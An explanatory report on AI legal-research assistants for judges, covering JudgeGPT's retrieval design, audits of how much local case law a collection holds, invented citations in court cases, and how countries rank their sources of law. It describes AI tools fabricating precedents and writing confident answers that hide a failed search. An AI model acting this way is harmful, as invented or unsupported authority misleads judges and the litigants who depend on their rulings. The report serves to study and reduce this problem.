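# How AI assistants for judges should handle thin precedent and contested legal sources

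## Judges' AI assistants and the sources of law they draw on

An AI assistant for judges is a language model that helps with legal research, summaries or drafting. It usually searches a collection of statutes and court decisions before it answers. Courts in Pakistan, India, Uganda, China and England use these assistants or are preparing to. The assistants need written local law to work from, but many courts have little of it.

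In an invented but ordinary case, a widow has farmed a plot for twenty years, and her late husband's brothers want it back, arguing that land of this kind stays in the husband's family. The country's succession statute protects widows in general terms but does not mention family land. The trial judge asks an assistant whether the brothers can evict her. The assistant finds no local decision on the point, perhaps because no court has made one or because the only judgment is in a paper file in another town. It still writes four well-organised paragraphs, concluding that anyone who occupies land openly for long enough can become its owner, so the brothers are too late. English law has a rule much like this, but the judge wanted to know whether it is the law in this district, between these parties.

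In a land dispute in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, a trial judge ruled on objections to a survey of the property and cited four precedents that an AI tool had invented, according to Pandit and Zaffar's *Inside India's courts, AI's growing role sparks concern* (2026). The judge told the state's High Court that he or she had relied on them in good faith and later could not find them in any authoritative database. The High Court let the order stand because the judge had still stated and applied the law correctly, according to Verdictum's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Won’t Vitiate Judicial Order If Legal Reasoning Is Sound*. India's Supreme Court was harsher, calling a ruling built on fabricated citations "misconduct" in late February 2026. In July it quashed another such verdict and ordered zero tolerance, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Supreme Court Quashes Verdict Based on AI-Generated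 Precedents* (2026).

The High Court let the Andhra Pradesh order stand because Indian courts had long agreed on how much weight a surveyor's report carries, which gave it settled principles to check the order against. A higher court reviewing the widow's case would have no such principles to apply.

### Three situations that lead to a wrong answer

The judge in the widow's case could have received a bad answer for any of three reasons, which often occur together but need different fixes.

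Precedent can be thin because the court has little case law that a computer can search. Judges give some decisions orally, clerks keep others only on paper, and some digital judgments lack the case number or date needed to find them. Courts can fix part of this. J20's *From Innovation to Inclusion*, a 2025 speech by South Africa's Deputy Chief Justice, describes a system that Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court is testing. The system restores missing case numbers, party names and dates in digitised judgments, with accuracy between 82% and 98%. More documents will often solve the problem, but not where no court has decided the point. In that case, the assistant should report that it found nothing.

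When custom applies beside statute, the judge needs evidence of what people in the community now accept, and a rule on whether custom or statute prevails when they conflict. Enlarging the collection of texts does little to help, because the practice the brothers rely on may appear in no text, or only in an old handbook that the community stopped following a generation ago.

The third source of trouble is a model trained mostly on other countries' law. Even where local law is plentiful and clear, the model may answer with the rule that appeared most often in its training data instead of the local one. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), warned judges in England and Wales that chatbots' "view" of the law "is often based heavily on US and historic law". The problem is likely to be larger for a country with a few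 thousand judgments online than for England, whose courts have published decisions for centuries. A mismatch can also arise within one country. The J20 speech opens with a young woman whose rural land claim reaches a court where the AI system was trained only on urban disputes in English, and the system mistranslates her case and pushes it down the queue. More local documents help, but developers also have to set up the assistant to use them and test whether it does.

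### Where a judge finds the law

Law, for a judge, means the rules that a court must apply, and they come from several sources. Four matter most here.

| Source | What it is | In the widow's case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A written rule that a legislature has enacted | The succession act, which protects widows but does not mention family land |
| Precedent | An earlier court decision that guides later cases on the same question | A past judgment on whether a widow may stay on family land, if one exists |
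| Received law | Foreign law that a country adopted by statute or constitution, often as it stood on a fixed date | The English rule on long occupation, if the country adopted it and has not replaced it |
| Customary law | Rules that bind because a community accepts and practises them, written or not | The brothers' claim that the land stays in the husband's family |

Sources also differ in force. A judge must follow binding authority and may consider persuasive authority. Whether a precedent is binding or persuasive depends mainly on which court decided it. In Pakistan, trial courts sit below the provincial High Courts, which sit below the Supreme Court. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes the decisions of the upper two tiers as "binding or highly persuasive" for trial judges. A foreign court's decision is at most persuasive, however well reasoned it is. Force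 also varies within a single judgment. The reasons the court needed to reach its result carry weight, a passing remark carries less, and the court's summary of one side's argument carries none.

Precedent can be thin even in a busy court system, partly because binding decisions come from the higher courts, which hear a dispute only if somebody can afford to appeal. In Pakistan, trial courts held about 82% of the 2.26 million pending cases in 2024. A question that arises mostly between poor farmers may come before trial judges there every month and never produce a binding precedent.

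Received law and foreign law are easy to mistake for each other. British rulers brought the common law, including its formal procedure and doctrine of precedent, to what is now Pakistan. After independence in 1947, the country kept much of it, including the procedural codes, and later added its own statutes and elements of Islamic jurisprudence. An English-looking rule in an assistant's answer may therefore be valid local law. It may also be a rule that the local legislature repealed long ago, or the modern English version of a rule that the country adopted in an older form. The judge cannot tell which from the rule's wording.

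Customary law is hard to capture in a searchable collection. Judgments and textbooks record what somebody understood a custom to be at a certain date, and the community may have changed its practice since. Lawyers call the current practice living customary law. An assistant can find the records, but judges usually have to learn the current practice from witnesses.

### How JudgeGPT works

JudgeGPT, an assistant for Pakistan's trial judges, is a good system to study because its builders have published how they made it. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash developed it with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the country's judges. They tested it in a randomised trial of 1,559 judges, some of whom received the tool. Districts with more exposure to the tool and to training in its use resolved more cases.

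The system is built on a language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. A language model is trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, or part of a word. Used alone, it answers from patterns it picked up in training. The builders added a collection of Pakistani law, which the system searches before each answer, and a standing instruction that judges do not see. Combining search with a language model in this way is called retrieval-augmented generation.

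Of the collection's 129,235 documents, 943 are statutes from the Pakistan Code and 128,292 are judicial opinions, dated from 1900 to 2024. The Supreme Court supplied 2,670 of the opinions, the Lahore High Court 7,539 and the High Court of Sindh 8,627. The remaining 109,456, about 85% of the opinions, came from easylaw.ai, a database that Pakistani judges commonly use when they write judgments. Mehmood and colleagues believe the collection comes close to the body of law that judges rely on in practice. Another court would need to check whether this is true of its own collection.

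Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts every document into passages of roughly 1,000 tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one, and 1,000 of them fill about two pages. Neighbouring passages share 128 tokens, so an argument that runs across a cut keeps some context on both sides.

When a judge types a question, a keyword search method called BM25 ranks the passages. A passage generally scores higher the more often it contains the question's words, and rare words count for more than common ones. The formula corrects for length so that long passages do not rank higher just for being long. The system attaches the ten highest-ranked passages, about twenty pages in all, to the question, and the model reads both and writes its answer. Footnotes in the answer point to the passages, which the judge can open to read the source.

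Keyword search works well on legal text. *LegalAssist* (Goyal, 2026) tested several methods on a benchmark in which a system must find the earlier Indian cases relevant to a given case. BM25, a keyword method, performed best, and neither search by meaning nor automatic rewording of the query consistently improved on it. The search by meaning used a small, general-purpose model, so a larger model or one built for law might do better. Answering a judge's one-line question is also a different task from matching a case to earlier ones, because the judge may not use the same words as older judgments. For example, a keyword search for "widow" and "evict" can miss a decision about a "relict" and "ejectment".

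Ranking also matters when precedent is thin, because the search can return the ten highest-ranked passages in the collection even if none of them is relevant. On a question that no Pakistani court has decided, those passages may only share some words with the question. Unless the developers add a relevance check, the model receives them in the same form as ten decisions directly on the point.

The hidden instruction, which judges cannot edit, tells the model that it is helping a Pakistani judge with research, summaries, drafting, translation and administrative work. It tells the model to base its answers on the judge's own text, "current Pakistan law" and the cases supplied, and to "make sure to only cite cases given to you".

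### What comes from the collection and what comes from training

Mehmood and colleagues state that JudgeGPT draws on both the retrieved passages and the "underlying capabilities of the base model", meaning its training. The hidden instruction allows this because it limits which cases the model may cite, but not which legal propositions it may state without a citation. Its phrase "current Pakistan law" can mean a statute in the ten passages or a rule imperfectly recalled from the model's training.

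In the widow's case, suppose the assistant's answer cites the succession act in a footnote but has no footnote for its sentence about long occupation. The judge can open the act and read it. The sentence about long occupation most likely came from the assistant's training data, perhaps from an English textbook, an Indian judgment or a law student's notes on the web. All the sentences are equally fluent, so only the footnotes show which ones rest on a source the judge can check.

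A footnote that links to a real judgment rules out the Andhra Pradesh problem, since the case exists, but the judge still has to check whether the passage supports the sentence it is cited for. A two-page extract can mislead if it comes from the part of the judgment that sets out the losing side's argument, or if it stops just before the court explains an exception. A passage can also be accurate but out of date. JudgeGPT's collection of opinions ends in 2024, so without an update the search cannot find a later Supreme Court decision that overturned one of them.

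An instruction in a prompt is also less reliable than a check in software. A model told to "only cite cases given to you" usually does so, but it can still cite others. A developer who wants certainty can add a program that compares every citation in the answer with the collection and removes any that do not match. No such program can catch a foreign rule stated without a citation.

### Who uses such assistants now

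On 31 July 2026, the Indian government told parliament that its Legal Research Analysis Assistant (LegRAA) was in its pilot phase (IANS, 2026, *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India*). The National Informatics Centre, the government's technology agency, built the tool. A February 2026 document from PIB, the government's press office, had already listed legal research among the tasks for which Indian courts use AI, along with translation and transcription. Bakshi (2026), in *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback*, reported on 3 June that the Supreme Court's draft rules would prohibit the use of AI to reach decisions.

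Uganda's judiciary has introduced upgraded research platforms and a judgment-writing tool, and it has approved a technology policy for 2026 that recognises AI for the first time. Kabahumuza (2026), in *Lawyers get WhatsApp-based AI legal research tool*, also describes PM Law AI, a private service launched on 30 October 2026 and open to judicial officers as well as lawyers. It had indexed just over 1,600 Ugandan legal documents, about one for every eighty in JudgeGPT's collection. Uganda is a smaller country with fewer decisions to collect, so the ratio does not measure how much is missing, but a search of 1,600 documents will find nothing on many questions that Ugandan courts have decided. When someone at the launch asked for a judge's most recent judgment, the service named one and sensibly added that the user would need to check for a later one.

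Judges in England and Wales have had secure versions of Microsoft Copilot, a general office assistant, since at least November 2025, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025). Legal assistants for the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, are still being planned. In *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, the UK Government announced on 9 June 2026 that it would develop them for research and case analysis and test them in controlled settings before any court used them. On 9 October 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary stated in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that AI may support judicial decision-making but may not replace it.

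China has gone further: Sabra's *AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems* describes a model that the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court adopted in June 2024. Its developers trained it on two trillion characters of Chinese legal text, and it drafts the reasoning for a judgment once the judge has reached a preliminary decision. Few countries have enough legal text to train a model this way.

Many judges use AI before their court provides an official tool. Sabra cites a UNESCO survey in which 41% of respondents had used a language model such as ChatGPT for work, while only 9% reported that their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training. A public chatbot has no court-approved collection to draw on, so it answers from its training or from the open web. Searching the web helps only if the court's decisions are available there.

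### What stronger models change

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the models available at the end of 2026 are far stronger. They reason better, follow instructions more closely, handle longer documents and can run several searches in succession, whereas JudgeGPT runs only one. They have also surpassed the models the English judiciary was describing in October 2025, when it wrote that public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning".

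This progress helps most with foreign law. A stronger model has usually learned more about smaller legal systems and is better at keeping to the local sources that a developer supplies. Some of the problem remains, because any model has little to learn from a country that publishes few judgments. No model can supply missing precedent when the judgments exist only on paper or no court has decided the question. Nor can a model work out what the widow's community accepts today if nobody has recorded it. Where statute and custom conflict, legislators and judges have to decide which one prevails.

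Better models make the judge's position harder in one respect. The English guidance lists signs that a chatbot may have written a document, including American spelling, unfamiliar citations and polished text with obvious errors of substance. Better models leave fewer of these signs. With a better model, the judge in the widow's case would get a better-argued answer than GPT-4 could have given, but would be even less able to tell from the prose that the search had found nothing.

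## Measuring how much local law the assistant can search

When an assistant finds no decision on whether the brothers can evict the widow, the judge needs to know how strongly that suggests none exists. This depends on coverage, the share of the relevant local law that is in the collection. A failed search is one that returns no relevant authority, whether or not one exists. It is good evidence that no court has decided the point if the collection holds nearly every land decision the country's courts have made, but weak evidence if the collection holds a third of them. A court can estimate coverage with a sample from its own registers and some arithmetic.

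### Why decisions are missing

Judges gave some rulings only orally. Many other decisions exist as text but were never "reported", meaning that editors did not choose them for the printed series called law reports. PacLII, the Pacific Islands Legal Information Institute, shows the gap. It is a free online collection started by the University of the South Pacific's law school. Its *Papua New Guinea Law Reports* has 2,211 reported decisions, none later than 2005. Its *National Court of Papua New Guinea*, which covers the country's senior trial court, had 11,702 decisions in June 2025, and its *Supreme Court of Papua New Guinea* had 3,755 in April 2026.

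Even these larger databases hold judgments from only a fraction of the cases the courts complete. According to the Supreme and National Courts of Papua New Guinea's *Report of the Judges 2019*, the National Court completed 4,633 cases that year. The courts' website carried 626 of its judgments, of which 474 were also on PacLII. The Supreme Court completed 223 cases, and 127 of its judgments were on PacLII. The courts' website carried 17 judgments from all the District Courts combined. Many cases settle or end without a reasoned judgment, so these figures don't measure the share of judgments that is online, but they show how much thinner the published record is below the Supreme Court.

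In Solomon Islands, the Local Courts have exclusive jurisdiction over customary land disputes, which are heard by lay members drawn from the area. According to the Solomon Islands National Judiciary's *Annual Trend Report National Judiciary 2015-2019*, these disputes take up all of the Local Courts' time. PacLII's *Local Court of Solomon Islands* has only 156 selected cases, going back to 1975, and its *Customary Land Appeal Court of Solomon Islands* has 143. PacLII's *High Court of Solomon Islands* has 5,037, but the High Court hears customary land appeals only on points of law or procedure. An assistant searching all three collections would therefore find mostly High Court decisions, which say the least about what the custom is.

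Paper records account for much of the rest. *The data revolution in justice* (Ramos-Maqueda and Chen) notes that courts have traditionally kept their records on paper, and that a database which omits cases may not be representative. The Solomon Star reported that Australia has given the Solomon Islands judiciary scanners for new and historic judgments. Software must turn a scan into text before it can be searched, and a faint or crooked page can come out as gibberish that no search will match. This happens in rich countries too. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested AI systems that look up American cases and found that 19.9% of the opinions the systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

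Other decisions are behind a paywall. vLex's *Access Papua New Guinea law online* advertises more than 10,000 reported and unreported judgments, going back to 1906. A court that subscribes to such a service still has to check whether the licence lets it copy the texts into an assistant's collection.

A large collection can leave out a whole tier of courts, as it does in Pakistan. Mehmood and colleagues report that lower-court judgments there are "not systematically digitized". To study judges' writing, they had to ask the judges on their training course to submit opinions, and collected about 4,000. JudgeGPT's collection of higher-court opinions suits a search for binding precedent, but it doesn't cover how trial judges handle questions that nobody appeals.

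### What the free collections hold

For many courts, the obvious starting point is a free collection such as PacLII, which covers 20 Pacific jurisdictions. PacLII's staff caution in *Who and What are We?* that its databases "may not be regarded as complete", because PacLII relies on courts and other agencies to send it material.

Africa has a group of related national sites that publish law. According to AfricanLII's *African Law Compendiums*, a University of Cape Town programme and the organisation Laws.Africa jointly run AfricanLII, whose search covers the open national collections. Judiciaries or governments run some of the national sites, including those of Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania, while universities and non-profit groups run others, including those of Malawi, Zambia and Ghana. AfricanLII's *LIIs in Africa Impact Report 2020* (2022) found that university and non-profit hosts have recurring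 trouble getting content from public bodies.

The sites differ greatly in size. Kenya Law's *All courts* listed 2,270 judgments dated 2026 when the newest was from 9 February. MalawiLII's *All courts* listed 126 for the year when its newest was from 9 March. ZambiaLII's *High Court of Zambia* listed 3,488 judgments for all years, the latest from 30 June 2026. In about six weeks, Kenya's courts had put online nearly two-thirds as many judgments as Zambia's site holds for its High Court in total. These figures don't measure coverage, because Kenya has more people and more judges than Malawi, and the counts leave out judgments that aren't online. Finding out how many are missing requires checking the courts' own records.

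### Running an audit

Auditors begin with a grid that counts the documents in the collection by year and subject for every court whose decisions the judge must follow or may consider. The grid would reveal, for example, that PacLII's *Provincial Land Court of Papua New Guinea* has 22 decisions from 2001 to 2022 and none for nine of those years. An empty year may mean that the court did not sit or that nobody sent in the files, and only the registry can confirm which.

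Statutes need a separate check because an out-of-date act looks like a current one. The auditors should take the acts that judges use most, compare each with the official gazette, and record the date of the latest amendment included in the collection. Laws.Africa's *Legislation Collections* lists the latest update as 5 July 2024 for Namibia, 6 February 2024 for Uganda and 31 December 2017 for Zimbabwe. An assistant that relied on a copy that old would quote Zimbabwean acts as they stood in 2017. Where a statute exists in several languages, the auditors should also record which version prevails, and a bilingual lawyer should check the translation of the key provisions against it.

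The auditors next draw an independent random sample of decided cases from the court registers, the books or databases in which clerks enter every case. A second online database is a poor substitute because it often gets its judgments from the same clerks. A judiciary's own published list is better. The Vanuatu Judiciary's *Judgments* page, for example, lists 2,698 judgments since 2017 with case numbers and decision dates, which makes comparison easy. But a list of judgments may leave out cases in which the judge gave no written reasons.

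The sample has to include cases from every registry. In Papua New Guinea, the Waigani registry in the capital completed 37% of the National Court's cases in 2019, and 21 other places handled the rest. The registers need cleaning before the sample is drawn. When the court searched its registries for duplicate cases that year, it removed 592 discrepancies. If a clerk cannot find the file for a sampled case, the auditors should record a missing decision, unless the register shows that the judge never gave one. Replacing the case with one that is easier to find would remove from the sample the missing decisions the audit is meant to count.

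Judges should see the results for each subject separately. An overall figure of 80% could combine 95% for tax appeals with 20% for family land, and the judge in the widow's case needs to know the family land figure.

### Estimating coverage from a sample

Ecologists count the fish in a lake by tagging some, releasing them and seeing what share of a second catch carries tags. The method is called capture-recapture, and it works for court decisions too. Suppose the collection holds 200 land decisions. The auditors draw 150 land decisions from the registers and find that 60 of them are in the collection. Coverage is therefore about 60 ÷ 150, or 40%. If 200 decisions are 40% of the total, about 500 exist. As a formula:

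total ≈ (number in the collection × number in the sample) ÷ number in both

Because the sample is small, the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 48%, which puts the total between about 420 and 620.

Sampling bias is a bigger worry than chance error. The formula assumes that decisions in the collection are no more likely to be sampled than decisions outside it. A random draw from a complete register meets that assumption. But a clerk who has to produce 150 old files will find the well-known cases first, and auditors in a hurry may take their sample from the case list in a textbook. Reported cases are then overrepresented in both the sample and the collection, which increases the overlap and makes coverage look better than it is.

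The error can be large. Suppose that 1,000 land decisions exist, 200 reported and 800 unreported. The collection has 160 of the reported decisions and 40 of the unreported ones. The auditors' sample also over-represents reported decisions, with 70 reported and 80 unreported. On average, 56 of the 70 and 4 of the 80 will be in the collection, making 60 matches. The auditors see the same three numbers as before (200, 150 and 60) and conclude that coverage is 40%, when it is actually 20%.

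Papua New Guinea's figures for 2019 are an extreme case. The judges' report counted 474 National Court judgments on PacLII, all of which were also among the 626 on the courts' own website. From these two lists, the formula estimates a total of 626 judgments, which would mean the website had every judgment, even though the court completed 4,633 cases that year.

The best remedy is a properly random sample. If the auditors cannot get one, they can estimate reported and unreported decisions separately. In the example, the estimates are 160 × 70 ÷ 56 = 200 reported decisions and 40 × 80 ÷ 4 = 800 unreported ones, which add up to the true total. But the second estimate is based on only four matches, so the auditors would want a larger sample of unreported cases before relying on it.

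### What a failed search means

Suppose three relevant decisions exist and coverage is 40%. Each decision then has a 60% chance of being outside the collection. If those chances are independent, the probability that all three are outside is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. Even a search that finds every relevant document in the collection would find none of the three more than one time in five.

| Coverage | Chance of finding nothing if one relevant decision exists | If three exist | If five exist |
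|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 51.2% | 32.8% |
| 40% | 60% | 21.6% | 7.8% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.8% | 0.03% |

The column for a single decision matters most to courts with thin precedent, and it shows the highest chance of finding nothing. Real searches also do worse than the table. If the search finds only 80% of the relevant documents in the collection, perhaps because older judgments use different words, the 21.6% chance of finding nothing rises to about 31%. The table also makes the generous assumption that each decision's chance of being missing is independent of the others. Three decisions from the same district will all be missing if nobody has scanned its files, so the chance of finding nothing is then closer to 60%.

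How much a failed search should raise the judge's estimate that no decision exists also depends on how often such questions have been decided. Suppose half of the land questions put to the assistant have one decision on the point and half have none. At 40% coverage, a failed search raises the probability that no decision exists from 50% to 62.5%. At 95% coverage, it rises to about 95%.

A successful search can mislead too. At 40% coverage, the chance of finding all three decisions is only 6.4%, so a judge who has found one or two will usually be missing another, which may be the one that changed the rule. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes invented or misquoted cases, which a reader can check against the record, from missed authorities, which nothing in the answer reveals. The only way to find a missed authority is to do the research again, but a judge can at least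 use the coverage figure to decide when that is worth doing.

### Invented citations in a court with thin records

Low coverage also makes it harder to tell an invented case from a real one. In *Gilmai v Tol* (2025), a housing official without a lawyer went to the National Court of Papua New Guinea to challenge his suspension without pay, which had lasted about 18 months. The defendants' lawyer gave the court written submissions that cited and summarised four Papua New Guinean cases. After the hearing, Justice Collier searched PacLII and vLex and found none of them.

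The court registry telephoned the lawyer and asked for copies by 4.30 that afternoon. She texted back that the cases "are not online but are reported and cited in administration law textbooks". At 3.13 the next morning she emailed the judge's chambers to admit that the cases had come from ChatGPT and that she had not checked them. The judge still dismissed the official's claim because he had used the wrong procedure, but she relied on a real decision that she had found herself. She declined to make the official pay the other side's costs, sent the judgment to the Law Society for investigation and ordered the lawyer to appear before another judge to show why she should not be cited for contempt of court.

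The lawyer's excuse was false but plausible in a country where so many decisions are offline. If 5% of 1,000 citations are invented, 50 are fake and 950 are genuine. If the collection covers 40% of genuine cases, 570 of those 950 are missing from it. A search therefore fails to find 620 of the cited cases, and only 50 of those, or 8%, are invented.

| Coverage | Genuine cases not found | Invented cases not found | Chance that a case not found is invented |
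|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 570 | 50 | 8% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 95% | about 48 | 50 | 51% |
| 99% | about 10 | 50 | 84% |

The table assumes that the cases people cite are as likely to be in the collection as any others. Well-known cases are probably more likely to be included, which would make a failed search somewhat more suspicious than these figures suggest, but the overall pattern still holds. CanLII, Canada's free database, is generally complete for decisions after 2001, so a Canadian tribunal could reasonably tell a litigant that checking a case takes "a simple search on CanLII", while a court with 40% coverage could not say this about its own collection.

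In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) put 100 questions about Ukrainian law to four commercial models. A program then checked every statute article the models cited against an index of articles that Ukrainian courts had cited. When the index was built from about 33,000 decisions, between 15% and 21% of the citations appeared to be invented. For the same answers, the figure fell to between 0.1% and 1.1% with an index built from 58 million decisions.

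Ovcharov also checked 54 articles that the small index had rejected in a fifth system's answers, and all 54 were real. The large index rejected four articles in all. Two had numbers higher than the last article in their code, so they were certainly invented. One was real, but no decision in the index had cited it. The fourth may have been a repealed provision, but Ovcharov could not confirm this. The small index had also made the models look especially unreliable on family and labour law, only because it held few citations to those codes. A court that compared models using a small index would mostly be measuring gaps in its own records.

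AI systems that check citations can also wrongly flag a genuine citation as false because it is missing from a database. The test by Liu and colleagues included 132 genuine citations missing from CourtListener, a free American database. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false. GPT-5 flagged 25%, because it more often searched elsewhere before classifying a citation.

### How often the tools get authorities wrong

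Courts have good reason to check. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, including 1,264 from that year. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *South Africa* (2025) records that South African courts have referred lawyers to their regulator over invented cases.

Chatbots invent legal citations less often than the first ones did, but the rate has not fallen steadily. Liu and colleagues had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft American legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. About a quarter of the citations from GPT-3.5 models were invented. The rate was 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, and 6.57% for the later GPT-5.1. These rates include only citations to cases that did not exist or whose name did not match the reference.

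Models do much worse when they have to find a case from memory. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) asked 21 models for American authorities without giving them a search tool. On the tasks that depended most on recall, 20 of the 21 gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time. Their training data presumably contained far more American law than law from Papua New Guinea or Malawi, so an assistant that relies on memory after a failed local search is unlikely to do better.

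Adding search helps but does not solve the problem. Williams cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Those figures include wrong statements of law as well as false citations.

The most useful figures for a smaller legal system come from Colombia. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used an AI grader to classify 5,140 citations of legal provisions by 15 models. Only 53.2% were correct. Another 45.2% cited a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6% cited a provision that did not exist. Three legal experts checked a subset by hand and agreed with the grader's flags in 91% of cases. On these figures, a program that checks only whether a provision exists would catch about one bad citation in thirty. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3%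 for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for the weakest model. Vendors have released stronger models since, but a court would still need to test the one it plans to use.

### The order of checks

Four questions settle whether a judge can use a citation, and it makes sense to ask the quickest first.

To check whether a cited case exists, the judge or clerk should look up its reference number as well as its name. One of the invented cases in *Gilmai v Tol* had the reference [2001] PGNC 103, in the form that PacLII uses for National Court decisions, and another was cited to a page in the law reports for 2000, a volume that PacLII has. If a different case appears at that number or page, the citation is wrong, however poor the coverage is. If the search finds nothing, the case remains unconfirmed, and the judge or clerk should ask whoever cited it for a copy, as Justice Collier did, or ask the registry of the court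 that supposedly decided it.

A program that removes every citation missing from the collection is safe for the assistant's own answers but not for the parties' submissions. At 40% coverage, it would remove most of the genuine cases a lawyer cited.

**Is the decision from the right court?** A real decision may come from another country or from a court whose rulings do not bind this judge. Williams mentions a New York judge who said a major problem in AI-generated filings is "jurisdictional slippage", such as ignoring the appeal court whose decisions control the case.

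Somebody has to open the judgment and read the passage in context to check that it says what it is cited for. The Colombian results suggest that this step will catch the most errors. AI can do a first pass. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 was given search tools and excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misdescribed holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page references, and more than half of its flags were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8, running in a different system, raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the errors.

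**Is the decision still good law?** A higher court may have reversed it, a later case may have overruled it, or the legislature may have amended the statute it interprets. Free databases often lack this information, and CourtListener has none. Courts that publish on PacLII can use LawCite, a free citator (an index of the later cases that cite a given decision). But a citator can list only the cases in its collection. If one later judgment overruled the decision and the collection covers 40% of judgments, there is a 60% chance that the overruling judgment is missing. If the point decides the case before the court, a clerk should therefore also ask the higher court's registry.

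## Setting the order of statute, custom, precedent and received law

Suppose the search succeeds, and the judge in the widow's case now has the succession act, an old judgment about family land, a written account of the brothers' custom and the English rule on long occupation. All four are genuine, but they conflict on who keeps the plot. Which one prevails depends on the country's order of sources. That order is itself law, written by legislatures and constitutional assemblies and interpreted by courts, and it differs between otherwise similar countries.

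Developers should therefore give the assistant the order of sources in writing and not expect the model to infer it. A keyword search ignores legal rank, so a long English judgment can appear above a one-sentence constitutional provision in the results. The model's training text also covers many legal systems, and it may apply the ranking that appeared there most often. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, break the choice of legal framework into several parts, including hierarchy (which source ranks higher), time (which version was in force when the events happened) and specificity (whether a special law displaces a general one). They argue that simple prompts handle these badly because a system has to consider them all at once.

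### How three countries rank their sources

At independence in 1975, Schedule 2 of Papua New Guinea's Constitution adopted custom as part of the "underlying law", the unwritten law that courts use when no statute applies. It excluded custom that was inconsistent with the Constitution or a statute, or "repugnant to the general principles of humanity" (quoted in Demian 2014, *On the Repugnance of Customary Law*). Schedule 2 also adopted English common law, and judges disagreed about whether custom had to come first.

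Papua New Guinea's *Underlying Law Act 2000* sets the order in which courts apply sources of law. Under sections 6 and 7, a court applies written law first, then any rule that courts have already made part of the underlying law, then customary law, and then English common law. If none of these covers the matter, the court must make a new rule suited to the country. *The Rule of Law, Economic Development, and Peace and Welfare* (Logan, 2022), a lecture by an Australian judge who also sits in Papua New Guinea, ranks the Constitution highest among written laws, followed by Organic Laws, Acts of Parliament, emergency regulations, provincial laws and subordinate legislation.

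Section 3 of Kenya's *Judicature Act* (1967), published by Kenya Law, sets the order. The Constitution comes first and other written laws second. English common law, equity (rules that English courts developed to soften the common law) and general statutes come third, as they stood on 12 August 1897 and so far as Kenyan circumstances permit. Customary law is not on that list, but a separate subsection requires courts to be "guided by" it in civil cases where a party is subject to it or affected by it. The section does not settle whether custom prevails over an English common-law rule, so developers of a Kenyan assistant would have to look for court decisions on the point.

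South African judges have a firmer duty under section 211(3) of the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996*, which requires them to use customary law wherever it is applicable. Only the Constitution and legislation specifically about customary law can override it. Section 39 governs how judges develop the law. In *31 Years of Law Reform in South Africa*, a lecture she gave as Chief Justice, Maya (2025) explained that the Constitution recognises common law and customary law and requires courts to develop both in line with constitutional values.

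| | Papua New Guinea | Kenya | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to use custom | Courts apply it before common law | Courts "shall be guided by" it in some civil cases | Courts must apply it when it is applicable |
| What displaces custom | Inconsistent written law, the Constitution's national goals and social obligations, basic rights | Inconsistent written law, or repugnancy to justice and morality | The Constitution, and legislation specifically about customary law |
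| Received law | English common law and equity just before 16 September 1975 | English common law, equity and general statutes of 12 August 1897 | Mainly Roman-Dutch law, with English additions |

In Papua New Guinea or Kenya, the succession act overrides the brothers' custom if the judge finds the two inconsistent. A South African widow would find that harder to argue under the wording of section 211(3) of the Constitution, because the act does not deal specifically with custom. She would probably rely on the Constitution's guarantee of equality instead.

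### Clauses that exclude "repugnant" custom

Demian traced the language of repugnancy to an 1849 ordinance in Natal, now part of South Africa. The ordinance preserved customary law except where it offended principles of humanity "recognized throughout the whole civilized world". Other British colonies in Africa passed similar clauses, which let judges measure custom against European ideas of morality. Many countries dropped them around independence, but Kenya's clause was still in the statute in December 2023. In *In re Estate of Rufus Ngethe Munyua (Deceased)* (1977), the High Court of Kenya traced that clause to a 1902 Order in Council.

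A model can't simply look up whether a custom is repugnant to justice and morality. If a judge asks, the model will tend to answer with the moral views most common in its training data, which comes largely from other countries. The assistant should instead quote the repugnancy test, list local decisions that applied it and leave the question to the judge.

Papua New Guinea's 2000 Act replaced the broad wording with narrower grounds, and section 24 ended the effect of the Schedule 2 provisions. A court may refuse to apply a custom that conflicts with written law, the national goals and social obligations in the Constitution, or basic constitutional rights, and it must give reasons on one of those grounds. Demian found that judges nevertheless kept using the older, more forceful phrase, which also appears in earlier cases. In *In re Miriam Willingal* (1997), for example, the court had to consider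 whether a custom of demanding a young unmarried woman as part of a compensation payment was contrary to the general principles of humanity. An assistant that learned the test from judgments could easily learn the one that Parliament had replaced.

### Cut-off dates for received law

A cut-off date fixes which version of foreign law a country received. Kenya and Papua New Guinea can therefore have received versions of the same English doctrine that are 78 years apart.

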